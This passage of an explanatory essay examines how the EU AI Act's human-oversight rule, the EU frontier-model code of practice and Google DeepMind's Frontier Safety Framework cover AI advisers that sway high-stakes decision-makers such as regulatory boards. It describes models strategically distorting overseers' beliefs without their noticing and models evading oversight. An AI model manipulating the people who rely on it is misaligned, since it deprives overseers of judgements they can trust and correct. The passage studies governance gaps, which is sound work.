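The Act's rule on human oversight, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 14*, comes closer to addressing deference. Developers must design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, override them and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The article specifically mentions systems that make recommendations for human decisions. But it applies only to high-risk systems, in fields such as employment, education and law enforcement, and an AI that briefs a technology regulator doesn't obviously belong to any of these fields. The EU also postponed these rules in 2026. According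 to the law firm VdA, they will apply to stand-alone systems from December 2027 and to systems built into products from August 2028.

Awareness of automation bias is a weak remedy, since people can know that a method is biased and still trust their own use of it. Article 14 of the EU AI Act is much stricter about AI that identifies people from biometric data. With some exceptions, such as for law enforcement, nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. A similar rule for a board's closest cases would probably achieve more than reminding its members about the bias.

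The EU's code of practice for the most advanced AI models comes closest to describing the board's situation. Its definition of harmful manipulation, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, includes strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of "high-stakes decision-makers", particularly when they are unaware of the influence or can't reasonably detect it. Companies that follow the code must always assess this risk, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A company using its model to win over regulators slowly would seem to fit the definition. An unplanned bias in a model's advice fits less well, because the distortion must be strategic, although a misaligned adviser might fall under the code's separate category of loss of control. The code is voluntary, and its drafters expected only about 5 to 15 companies to face the obligations it covers.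 Those companies would assess their own models rather than the boards that rely on them.

Google DeepMind tests its models against a similar threshold. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes settings, enough to make severe harm more likely. King says the company bases its tests of models such as Gemini 3 Pro on its manipulation experiments. Decisions about AI safety could be one of those settings. But the company calls the threshold exploratory and treats manipulation as a form of misuse, so an adviser that nobody was misusing would fall outside it. The framework has a separate threshold for models that might be able to evade basic oversight and undermine human control.

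Google also argues against costly security measures for models that reach the manipulation threshold, partly because manipulation causes harm more slowly and society can defend itself. That argument is reasonable for propaganda aimed at the public, which journalists and rival parties can expose, but it is less reassuring for a board whose members believe they reached their conclusions themselves, because none of them has a reason to start defending the board.
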